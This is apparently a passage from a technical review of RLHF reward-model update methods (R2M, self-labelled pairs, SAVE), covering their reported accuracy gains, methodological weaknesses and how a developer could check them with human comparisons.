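| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Final layer updated on self-labelled pairs, no activations | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of activations | 25.4% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The comparison with noise suggests that the activations contain useful information. Huang and colleagues also found that a policy's later layers represent two preferred responses as more alike than a preferred and a rejected one. The policy may therefore have learned information about preferences in its earlier training that the reward model lacks. With this policy, R2M raised accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6%. This is a large gain for a method with no new labels, but the test doesn't show whether the reward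 model became more accurate on the trained policy's responses.

R2M also has a loss term that widens the score differences within each group, because responses become more alike late in training. The researchers argue that this won't create false distinctions, since the term's gradient is zero when all the scores are equal. But the term first standardizes the scores, so differences of hundredths in one group count as much as differences of several points in another. Random errors may cancel over many groups, as the researchers argue, but a consistent bias would grow.

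In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested updating a reward model only on best-versus-worst pairs that it had labelled itself. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a policy as it trained, then updated a 3B Skywork reward model on the responses it scored highest and lowest. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed at 76.0% with one policy and rose from 76.0% to 76.1% with another. Unlike the student in West-of-N, this reward model has no separate teacher, so it can only relearn its own ranking with wider margins.

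Their alternative, SAVE, predicts the average reward for each prompt as an anchor. Training raises the scores of responses above the anchor and lowers those below it. Early in training, SAVE excludes responses whose scores are within about 1.1 of the anchor. SAVE raised average benchmark accuracy to 76.7% and 77.3% with the two policies, compared with 76.4% for further training on stored preference data.

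In one of the paper's examples, the policy was asked for the topic of a passage and gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". They scored 7.47 and 7.72, the lowest and highest in their group. A best-versus-worst pair would teach the reward model to prefer one phrase to the other. SAVE treated both as good because they scored above its anchor of 5.38.

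The average score of that group must lie between 7.47 and 7.72, so the anchor was wrong by more than 2 points. A perfect prediction would have put one answer above the anchor and the other below it. When the team used each group's actual average as the anchor, benchmark accuracy fell to about 69%. SAVE's advantage may come from training the anchor on scores from other prompts, which can help it identify when a whole group is good or bad. Those scores still come from the original reward model and the preferences it learned.

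The theory behind SAVE has a similar difficulty. It assumes that policy optimization increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's responses, which makes those responses informative to train on. But the reward model's own labels are also least reliable on these responses.

The policies improved modestly. Training a new Qwen3-4B policy against the improved reward model raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 54.2%, each with a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. In the same experiments, R2M raised the win rate by 0.3 points for the Qwen3-4B policy and 1.1 points for a Qwen2.5-3B policy, much less than the R2M paper reported.

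A developer can check any of these updates by asking people to compare a few hundred pairs of the current policy's responses. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a gain as large as R2M's on UltraFeedback but probably not one as small as SAVE's. The developer can then add these comparisons to the reward model's next training set, as long as they collect new ones for the next check.
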